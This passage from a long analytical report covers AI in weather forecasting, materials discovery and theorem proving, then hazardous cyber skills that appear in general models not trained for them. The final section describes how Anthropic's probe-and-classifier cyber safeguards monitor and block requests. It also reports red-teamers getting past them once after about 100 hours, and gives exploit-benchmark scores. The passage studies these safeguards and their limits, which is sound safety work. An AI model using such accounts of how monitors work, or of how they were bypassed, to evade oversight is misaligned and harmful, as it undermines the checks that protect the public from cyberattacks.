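where the outcome is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for heat records was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble.

The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 and the newer ECMWF data that the researchers mainly used each contained over 600,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, but they shared only about 317,000. Judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble was better at some times of day. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI models, but by less. WeatherNext 2's score was 10% better than the ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

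Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and also found an advantage on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. The evidence is thin for records broken by a very wide margin. There were only 28 cases in the whole year at the most extreme heat threshold, many probably from the same events. Much of the AI models' advantage at that threshold came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

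These results weaken the claim that AI forecasts fail beyond past records, but they don't show that the models can forecast weather unlike any in their training data. A record in one place may resemble weather elsewhere in that data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly for this reason.

### Proposing new crystals

GNoME searches for crystals (repeating arrangements of atoms) that would be stable if made. It generates some candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. It also proposes chemical formulas, and other software tries possible arrangements of the atoms for each one. A graph network then predicts each candidate's energy, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones. The results become training data for the next round, so the network improves as the search goes on.

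A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other substances with the same elements, in the same proportions, has lower energy. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB, with an energy of −1.2 electronvolts per atom relative to the pure elements. A proposed crystal AB₂ could break down into AB and pure B. Two thirds of the atoms would then be in AB and one third in pure B, which gives an average of

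(2 × −1.2 + 1 × 0) / 3 = −0.8

AB₂ is therefore stable only if its energy is below −0.8 electronvolts per atom and below the energy of every other possible mixture. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. Real crystals form at higher temperatures, where different elements often share positions at random.

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of which GNoME predicted to be stable. According to labindex, an online index of AI research, the share of stability predictions that proved correct rose from 50% to 80%, and laboratories had made 736 of the structures, about 0.2% of the stable ones. Other scientists made these crystals independently, which is good evidence that GNoME can recognise stable crystals, but not that its list led anyone to a useful material.

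MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in *Nature* in January 2025, is a diffusion model that starts with random elements in random positions and refines them into a crystal. The researchers trained it further on crystals with known properties so users can request a certain stiffness, magnetism or chemical composition. For a laboratory test, they requested a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Their partners made one of the suggested materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals.

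That is a good result for a target set in advance, but it is only one material, and its novelty is in doubt. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in 2025 that chemists had described the compound decades earlier and that it was in MatterGen's training data. The Microsoft team had reported that the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were mixed instead of occupying separate positions as predicted. Whether the material is new depends largely on whether ordered and disordered versions count as different compounds.

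In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection of the crystals that GNoME had predicted to be stable. They found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful at once. Some were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained rare radioactive elements that make practical use unlikely. The two scientists preferred to call the entries "proposed compounds" rather than materials, because they think a material should have some demonstrated use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other scientists had made.

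Both sides could be right, because GNoME may predict stability well and still list few useful crystals. Nobody trained it to judge usefulness, and there is no archive of useful and useless materials comparable to the ERA5 weather archive.

### The A-Lab dispute

A predicted crystal also needs a method for making it. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) says that scientists had predicted hundreds of thousands of materials but were slow to test whether they could be made. To speed up this testing, the lab created the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. It can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person.

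*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers chose the targets using stability data from the Materials Project, a public database, and from Google DeepMind. Language models trained on published research suggested the first recipes. When a recipe failed, another program used the results to choose a different one.

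Outside chemists soon questioned whether the A-Lab had identified its products correctly. X-rays scatter from a powder in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A new pattern may indicate a new material, but it could also come from a mixture of two crystal structures, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University. In 2024 a group that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had misidentified as new, ordered ones.

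In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After re-examining the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

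Much of the engineering result stands after the correction, since 36 successes is still a high rate for an automated laboratory. But the correction withdraws the claim of discovery that made the paper famous. The A-Lab made mistakes in interpreting the data, which specialists had to re-examine, and its speed did not help with this.

### From a prediction to a finished result

Forecasters can check every weather forecast within days against observations from thousands of places, at no extra cost, and what they need to predict stays the same from year to year. When ECMWF's AI model began to produce false rain, forecasters could see the error on a map. A predicted crystal may go untested for years, and the test result may be ambiguous. Even a confirmed crystal may be too expensive, toxic or fragile to use, and different industries need different properties. GNoME's developers could automate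 the energy calculation but not these judgements.

A good forecast is also close to what the user wants. Meteorologists still adjust forecasts and decide when to issue warnings, but the specialised model does most of the prediction. General AI has so far been added mainly for supporting tasks. For example, ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) explores skills for AI agents that help people find and use forecast data.

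In materials science, developers are giving general models a more central role. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab's "lab in the loop", which runs experiments and suggests the next ones. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's leaders, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to build AI scientists that work with robotic laboratories. Later that year, Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain that would work with its general model Gemini.

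A narrow agent may be enough to make a chosen material in the laboratory. The original A-Lab planned, acted and corrected its course, but only within a small set of operations on powders, much as AlphaGo could act only on a Go board. Choosing worthwhile targets and noticing when a result has another explanation draw on much broader knowledge, and a general model is most tempting for those tasks.

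## Theorem-proving systems and their reliance on general language models

A proof is much easier to test than a new crystal. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects it. An AI system can therefore attempt millions of theorems and learn from its successes without a laboratory or a human marker. This should make mathematics one of the easiest capabilities to advance separately, and specialised systems did reach silver-medal standard in the leading competition for school students. But the most important proofs of 2026 came largely from general models and agents built on them.

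### How Lean scores an attempt

A proof in Lean starts from a goal, the statement to prove. Each command, called a tactic, either finishes a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives the example of proving that any natural number *n* greater than 0 is less than 2*n*. One tactic splits this into two cases, one where *n* is 0 and one where *n* is one more than another natural number. The first case takes only one more tactic, because it rests on the false assumption that 0 is greater than 0, while the second takes several.

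For training, the simplest score is the one in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025):

reward = 1 if Lean accepts the proof, 0 if it does not

This score is exact, but it gives no partial credit, unlike the error that AlphaFold learned from. A proof with one faulty step scores 0, the same as nonsense. As in the parity experiment, a learner that never succeeds gets no information about how to improve. *Rewarding the Unlikely* therefore assumes that training starts with a language model that can already prove some theorems.

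The score can also be wrong if the statement or the software around the kernel contains a mistake. Kripner and Straka's prover found 12 false proofs that passed because a tool for running Lean one tactic at a time didn't use the kernel to check each step. The system in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) correctly disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been a theorem since the early 2000s, because the version lacked a necessary hypothesis. People can fix these problems, and few other fields have a training signal this reliable.

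Formal proofs are scarce. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contains about 255,000 proofs. That is very little compared with the text a language model learns from, so developers of provers have needed other training material.

### Geometry from scratch

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is the clearest case of mathematical skill without general knowledge. It combines a language model with a conventional program called a symbolic engine. The language model generates possible additions to a figure, such as a new point, and the engine works out what follows from them. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on synthetic proofs, which a computer can produce in bulk by drawing random figures and deducing facts about them.

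Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, could solve 83% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) over 25 years, up from 53%, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It solved one problem from 2024 within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. To do so, it added a point E that formed a right angle with two existing points, which created the similar triangles the proof needed.

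Google DeepMind says the newer language model is based on Gemini, its general model, but was trained from scratch on about ten times as much synthetic data as the earlier one. It probably used Gemini's design but not what Gemini had learned in training, so the improvement is not good evidence that general pretraining helps. The symbolic engine had also become about a hundred times faster.

School geometry suits this approach because it has a small vocabulary of points, lines and circles. Generating worthwhile problems at random is much harder in algebra or number theory, which draw on a wider range of ideas. For those subjects, DeepMind started from problems people had written.

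### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind's AlphaProof proves statements in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind first pretrained the system's network on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it to imitate the steps of human proofs in Mathlib. This gave the network enough skill to begin receiving rewards in reinforcement learning.

A general model supplied AlphaProof's practice problems. DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate mathematics from ordinary language into Lean, and used it on about a million problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 for each original problem. AlphaProof could practise even on mistranslated problems, because each was still a precise statement to prove or disprove.

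AlphaProof finds proofs by searching a tree of possible tactics, using a method adapted from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. A neural network suggests which tactics to try, and Lean computes the result of each one. In NanoProof, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, the network also estimates how much of the proof is left, and the reward for a complete proof is minus its depth. If one tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more tactics, the proof uses nine tactics but has a depth of six. The reward therefore favours dividing a problem into parts that the system can solve separately.

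The network improves by training on each proof that Lean accepts, then attempts harder problems. AlphaProof kept learning during the competition. When it could not solve a problem, it generated variations, proved or disproved them, and trained on the results until it could prove the original. This resembles the theorem by Wang, Nichani and colleagues, in which easier versions of a task make the full task learnable.

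At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

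Kripner and Straka list the computation that DeepMind reported for AlphaProof in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one chip running for a day. Pretraining took 10 TPU-days, translation 100,000 and the main reinforcement learning 80,000. Training on variations of each test problem took another 500 per problem. AlphaProof's own network therefore received very little general training. It relied on a general model, Gemini, mainly for translation, and these figures exclude the computation used to train Gemini.

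This dependence resembles AlphaFold's reliance on public protein databases. Once the translated problems exist, another developer can train a prover on them without the translator.

### Provers with and without pretraining

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) reports the cleanest test of whether general knowledge helps a prover, and one of the oldest. Polu and Sutskever trained OpenAI's GPT-f to write proofs in Metamath, a formal language whose main library then held about 38,000 proofs. They started some networks from scratch and others from a model pretrained on web text, with or without further pretraining on code or on a mix of code and mathematics. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each network proved.

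| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web text, then code and mathematics | 34.8% | 42.6% |

In the larger network, pretraining raised the score by 11 points, and ordinary web text accounted for 8 of them. Without pretraining, making the network more than four times larger added less than 3 points. The benefit of pretraining nearly doubled with size, which is evidence against the idea that larger provers would need general text less.

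Polu and Sutskever thought that most of what carried over might be shallow, such as handling syntax. But training on mathematics helped more than training on code alone, which suggested to them that some of it was deeper. Neither explanation requires the prover to use facts about the wider world.

The result may also depend on the small amount of formal data available. The training set held only about a billion tokens, so the networks trained from scratch went through it about 18 times. Pretraining should matter less for a system that can generate its own training data. GPT-f did this on a small scale, and the larger pretrained network's score rose from 42.6% to 47.2% after two rounds of learning from its own searches.

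NanoProof is a more recent attempt to build a prover from scratch. Kripner and Straka trained a billion-parameter network on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 steps from human proofs. They then used reinforcement learning on about 97,000 translated problems. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark drawn from olympiads and undergraduate courses. BFS-Prover, which builds on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 73%.

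That gap may come from a difference in computation, so it doesn't show that NanoProof needed general knowledge. Pretraining BFS-Prover's base model took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, 2,000 times as many as NanoProof used in total. AlphaProof used similar methods to NanoProof and got far better results, but it used over 60,000 times as many operations. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with a good search could match a large general model given equal computation.

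### How general models overtook the specialists

Most developers of specialised provers start from an existing language model and train it further. *Goedel-Prover* (2025), for example, began with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had made for theorem proving. The team trained two translators, one of them on examples written by Claude, and used them to produce 1.64 million formal statements. An existing prover attempted each statement 16 times. The team used Lean to identify the correct proofs, trained a new prover on them, and then repeated the process with the new prover.

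By 2026, researchers were getting better results from general models they had not trained further. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an open model access to Lean and let it keep trying until it had a proof. Moalla and colleagues did the same with several models in a system called h1. The table compares these two systems with specialised provers, mostly on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition.

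| System | Underlying model | What its developers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | Language model with 671 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on formal proofs, with problems split into subgoals | Among the leading provers of 2025 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | Language model with 32 billion parameters | Synthetic training problems and practice at correcting its own proofs | 12.8% of PutnamBench |
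| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Closed language model | Training in the use of tools such as Lean | 86.5% of PutnamBench |
| h1 (2026) | GPT-5.5 | Software for working with Lean | 99.7% of PutnamBench |
| Eureka (2026) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Software for working with Lean | 99.7% of PutnamBench |

The newer systems had better base models and different budgets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. DeepSeek may also have included formal proofs when it trained its general model, so "no task-specific training" means only that Ganguly and colleagues did none themselves. Still, someone who wants a strong prover no longer has to train a specialised model. Eureka's proofs cost about 17 cents per PutnamBench problem at DeepSeek's prices, including failed attempts.

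General models also did well on research mathematics. Moalla and colleagues tested systems on 100 conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. AlphaProof had proved 50 of them. A cheap DeepSeek model running in h1 matched that number with a spending limit of under 30 cents per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 78. With the same OpenAI model, h1 also settled eight problems that a public collection listed as open.

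Even elaborate software around a general model may add little. Goedel-Architect divides a proof into smaller results and assigns them to separate agents. It solved 597 PutnamBench problems in four attempts per problem, with informal proofs as guidance. h1 used the same main model with no imposed plan and solved 598 in one attempt per problem, at a lower estimated cost.

These general provers can also write programs. Lean can express properties of programs as well as theorems, and Eureka completed 850 of 866 program verification tasks, including all 77 that required it to write the program as well as prove it correct. Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised system, completed the proofs for 62.3% of the same 77 tasks when it was given finished programs. Eureka's agents also search files, run commands and start helpers. The best way to get a strong prover in 2026 therefore also produces programming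 skill and agency, even if neither is strictly necessary for proving theorems.

### The proofs of 2026

In January, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic, formalised them in Lean. The results were modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls these problems low-hanging fruit. One of them had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. The division of labour is still significant, because the specialised system worked from arguments that the general model had found.

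DeepMind made a similar change with AlphaProof Nexus, in which AlphaProof became an optional tool rather than the whole prover. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise proof outlines, and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. The system settled nine open Erdős problems. Ganguly and colleagues note that a basic loop of writing and checking later settled the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Moalla and colleagues found that h1, using the same language model, did better than the full DeepMind system on five of the problems, at lower cost.

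In August OpenAI published solutions by Astra, a model it had not yet released, to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs of all ten. Anthropic then announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved this theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was formalising a very long argument. *AIProver* (2026) attributes the formal proof to an agent that worked with Lean and search tools over many turns.

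On 8 September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI formulated the result fully in Lean. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that blowup can happen without an outside force. Terence Tao discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

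Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The problem had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude was well ahead by the end.

Computers checked the proof's 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Separately written checkers also accepted the proof. The remaining risk was that the code proved a different statement. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which people had written for the project described in *Formalizing zeta and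 L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two programs confirmed that it was identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for mathematicians, written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November draft reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A shorter Lean version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

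These results are strong evidence of what general models can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence that broad training was necessary, because no one has put comparable effort into a prover trained only on mathematics.

### What general models contribute

Specialised provers have relied on general language models most openly for translating problems into formal language. AlphaProof, Goedel-Prover and NanoProof all trained on problems that AI had translated. Translation requires the ability to interpret mathematical writing, including what it leaves unstated, but it does not require an agent or much knowledge outside mathematics.

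General models are also good at planning in ordinary language, so they can propose an overall argument before anyone works out the details in Lean. On MiniF2F, the 32-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 scored 86.1% on its own and 95.1% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner, according to figures that Kripner and Straka collected. Some of the nine-point gain may have come from the extra computation that the planner added.

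Knowledge of existing mathematics probably matters more in research than in competitions. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Riemann proof uses. Training a prover only on Mathlib would leave out results that nobody had yet formalised. On a benchmark about random processes, Eureka proved 111 of 114 statements that used existing definitions, but only 243 of 336 that involved objects Mathlib does not define. However, developers could supply such knowledge with a collection of mathematics papers, without training the model in chemistry or email writing.

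Long projects require something closer to agency. One successful h1 attempt ran for 95 hours, and another produced 7,124 lines of proof. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system of agents formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of proof. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. A system working at that length has to keep track of unfinished parts and abandon approaches that fail. This fits the argument that research needs agency, but the agency could be narrow, as it was for AlphaGo, if the only possible actions were edits to a Lean file. Eureka runs its agents in isolated containers without internet access, which restricts what they can do there, but the underlying model still has all its other skills.

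### Distilling a prover

A developer might use a general model as a teacher and train a smaller system to imitate only its mathematics, using Lean to filter out the teacher's mistakes. Material for an attempt already exists. Ganguly and colleagues have released all of Eureka's recorded runs, including the model's full reasoning, to researchers who request access. The successful searches alone contain nearly 200 million tokens of reasoning.

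If the student copied only goals and the tactics that solved them, it could become something like AlphaProof, with no knowledge of people or laboratories. It could plausibly far surpass NanoProof, especially if it continued to learn by reinforcement from Lean. If the student also copied the reasoning, it would probably do better on long proofs, but it would also learn to plan, search files and recover from errors. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen found that such habits carry over between quite different agentic tasks.

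The small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* did not pick up skills that their teachers no longer showed, but nobody appears to have tried this kind of distillation with a leading prover. It is also unclear how small a network could be and still plan a research proof. Like any narrow model made from a general one, a distilled prover could be built only after the general model existed, so it would not let mathematics advance before general capabilities.

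The choice of subject would matter as much as the method. A student trained on pure mathematics could be nearly as limited as AlphaGeometry, but one trained to verify software would have to follow closely what programs do and notice where they fail to meet their specifications. Eureka found ten verification statements that were false as written, and a similar ability to spot broken assumptions is useful for attacking software.

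## Hazardous skills in general models that were not trained for them

A company that trains its models to write and check reliable code may improve their hacking without trying to. Anthropic's 2026 models come close to a natural experiment on this. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5 in July, it said it had intentionally avoided training either that model or its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8 and was far better at attacking software.

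### How far Opus 5 caught up

Anthropic compared the two models with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. The company switched off the safeguards, so the scores reflect what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

Two of the tests give a model known flaws in a web browser and count how often it builds a complete exploit, one that takes control of the program. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome, and the other test uses flaws in Firefox. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many steps that depend on one another. In OSS-Fuzz, the model must find flaws in open-source software without clues and then try to exploit them.

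The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 the new model covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For ExploitBench, this is (99 − 2)/(132 − 2), or about 75%.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: attempts that gave a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
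| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% | 99% |

The 99% figure is for finding flaws, and it overstates how dangerous Opus 5 had become. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 built only 4 complete exploits, which is 31% of the way from Opus 4.8, which built none, to Mythos 5, which built 13. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 also closed less of the gap when only complete successes counted (55%) than when partial successes were included (87%). The CyScenarioBench figure is the least reliable because Anthropic used only nine challenges.

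The underlying improvement was probably less sudden than the jump from 2 exploits to 99 suggests. ExploitBench also counts how many of 16 milestones a model reaches on the way to a complete exploit. In attempts where the software prompted the models to keep trying, the average rose from 5.56 to 10.14, which is less than double. A complete exploit requires every step to succeed, so moderate gains at each step multiply. If an exploit took ten independent steps, raising the success rate at each from 60% to 87% would raise the overall rate from 0.6% to 25%. The actual rates were similar, at 0.5% and 24%, although real steps are not independent. A developer that counts only complete exploits could therefore see almost no hazard in one model and a great deal in the next.

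Anthropic also did not optimise its cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, for cyber tasks, and the model built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Among these three models, attack skill rose with general ability even though Anthropic was not aiming for it.

### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. In a better-defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model had, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 completed the third, an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

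AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them. The simulated networks had no defenders who responded to an attack, so the results are weak evidence about well-defended organisations.

These findings are less reassuring than Anthropic's, which put Opus 5 well behind Mythos 5. The difference may come from the skills the tests require. AISI builds its networks around common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker needs planning and persistence more than the ability to write difficult new exploits. But CyScenarioBench also tests planning, and Opus 5 was clearly behind on it. Both sets of tests have so few scenarios that it is hard to know which result is more typical.

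### Why exploitation lagged

General ability alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was better than Opus 5 at writing exploits. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with margins of error of several points. If exploit-writing depended only on what the index measures, the two models should have been about equally good at it.

One candidate is the ability to sustain progress on long tasks. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at exploiting known flaws when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. A similar gap appeared outside hacking, when Anthropic asked both models to run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and delivered 17 unranked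 designs, then none, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

Three runs are too few to establish much, and AISI's long simulated attacks did not show the same weakness. But if models still fall short at exploitation because they struggle to keep working through long tasks, what they lack is agency. Customers want agency for ordinary work, so companies would probably improve it whether or not they cared about hacking.

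The other possible explanations are network size and training on cyber tasks. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, so it may well be a smaller network. A larger network might hold more of the obscure technical detail that exploits require. The role of training is harder to assess because it depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos.

### Whether Anthropic trained Mythos for cybersecurity

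Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has hypothesised that the Mythos models did receive cyber training.

The public evidence fits both general progress and targeted training. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made a striking leap on many tests, as expected if its hacking skill came from general progress. On Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills, Mythos Preview showed a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. General progress could cause such a jump, particularly if exploits require many steps to succeed, but so could targeted training.

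Anthropic's wording is also weaker for Mythos than for Opus. A company that has not "explicitly trained" a model to write exploits, as Anthropic says of Mythos, might still have included some security problems among its coding tasks. The phrase it uses for Opus, "intentionally avoided", seems to rule that out. Anthropic also introduces Opus 5's cyber results by stating that it did not deliberately train the model on such tasks, but its introduction to Mythos 5.1's results has no such statement. The omission is only a hint, since a company has less reason to make the point about a model it sells to security professionals.

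If Mythos 5 had no cyber training, its lead over Opus 5 came from size, the ability to work for longer or some other general quality, and hacking is even more closely tied to general skill than the table suggests. If it did have cyber training, part of its lead came from that training, and to that extent Anthropic limited Opus 5's hacking separately from its other skills by leaving the training out. In either case, Opus 5 was far better at hacking than Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic avoided cyber training for both.

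### What "not deliberately trained" leaves open

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ in more than one way, so we can't tell from comparing them which part of the training improved the hacking. Anthropic publishes few details of what it changed between versions. It says the largest gains were in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, and that Opus 5 is much better at verifying its work and trying again until it succeeds. Mehta and colleagues found that habits of this kind carried over between different agentic tasks, so they are a plausible source of the improvement in hacking.

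Even if its training avoided cyber tasks, Opus 5 could also pick up cyber knowledge from public web text and other training datasets. Some of the data was synthetic, so Opus 5 could have acquired skills from the models that generated it, though Anthropic does not say which models it used.

This makes the case weaker as evidence about deep bundling. A model that had read nothing about security might have improved much less. But developers who want a good programming model will normally train it on public code and the discussions around it. For them, leaving hacking out of the practice tasks does not keep the skill low. It may still keep the skill lower than it would otherwise be, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how well Opus 5 would have done with cyber training.

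### Trying to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7

While training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills, so that they would be weaker than its other abilities.

The resulting model, Opus 4.7, was weaker than Mythos Preview but far from harmless. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, the test of triggering known flaws, and Mythos scored 83%. For AISI's expert-level tasks, the personal blog monkfrom.earth lists scores of 48.6% for Opus 4.7, 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

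These gaps don't measure the experiment's effect, because Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview in general and would have scored lower anyway. The right comparison is with a second copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention. Opus 4.7 could still solve almost half of the expert tasks, only slightly fewer than a leading competitor. In the research on removing knowledge, most successful removals involve subjects with their own training material. Hacking shares much of its material with programming, which may explain why the model kept so much of this skill.

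By the time of Opus 5, Anthropic was relying mostly on safeguards to keep attack skills from the public.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, and the same is true of the later versions. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having identical weights, so any extra safety in Fable comes from its safeguards.

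The cyber safeguards use a small program called a probe to monitor the model's internal activity during every conversation and flag anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the safeguards combine its assessment with the probe's to determine which to block. When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers it instead on most of Anthropic's products.

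These safeguards triggered so consistently on the cyber tests that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. With the safeguards off, the same model built a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5, which Anthropic had avoided training on cyber tasks, managed 52.4% without its safeguards. On this test, Fable 5.1's safeguards therefore kept the skill from the public more effectively than avoiding cyber training did for Opus 5.

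That advantage lasts only while the safeguards hold. Anthropic hired outside testers to attack the similar safeguards on Opus 5. One team spent about 100 hours and completed a single forbidden task, using an approach tailored to that task. Another team failed after 16 hours, and a third failed after running an automated attacker 150 times per task. These results are encouraging, but a criminal group or a government could spend far longer.

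The safeguards also block useful work. Mowshowitz notes that the classifiers' trigger rate on one set of engineering tasks fell from 42% to 5% when Anthropic loosened them for Opus 5. Anthropic did this partly by letting the model look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who wrote it, but not in finished programs whose source code is unavailable, which more often helps attackers. Anthropic then applied the same rule to Fable 5.1.

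The boundary is a sensible compromise, but it is based on who is likely to be asking, not on a division between skills. Someone attacking open-source software also has the source code.

Anthropic also offers some of the defensive benefit through a narrower product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Enterprise customers can use it without direct access to the model. This makes the most hazardous uses harder to reach than they would be through a chatbot, but Anthropic must still build and protect the full model.

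### The models that followed

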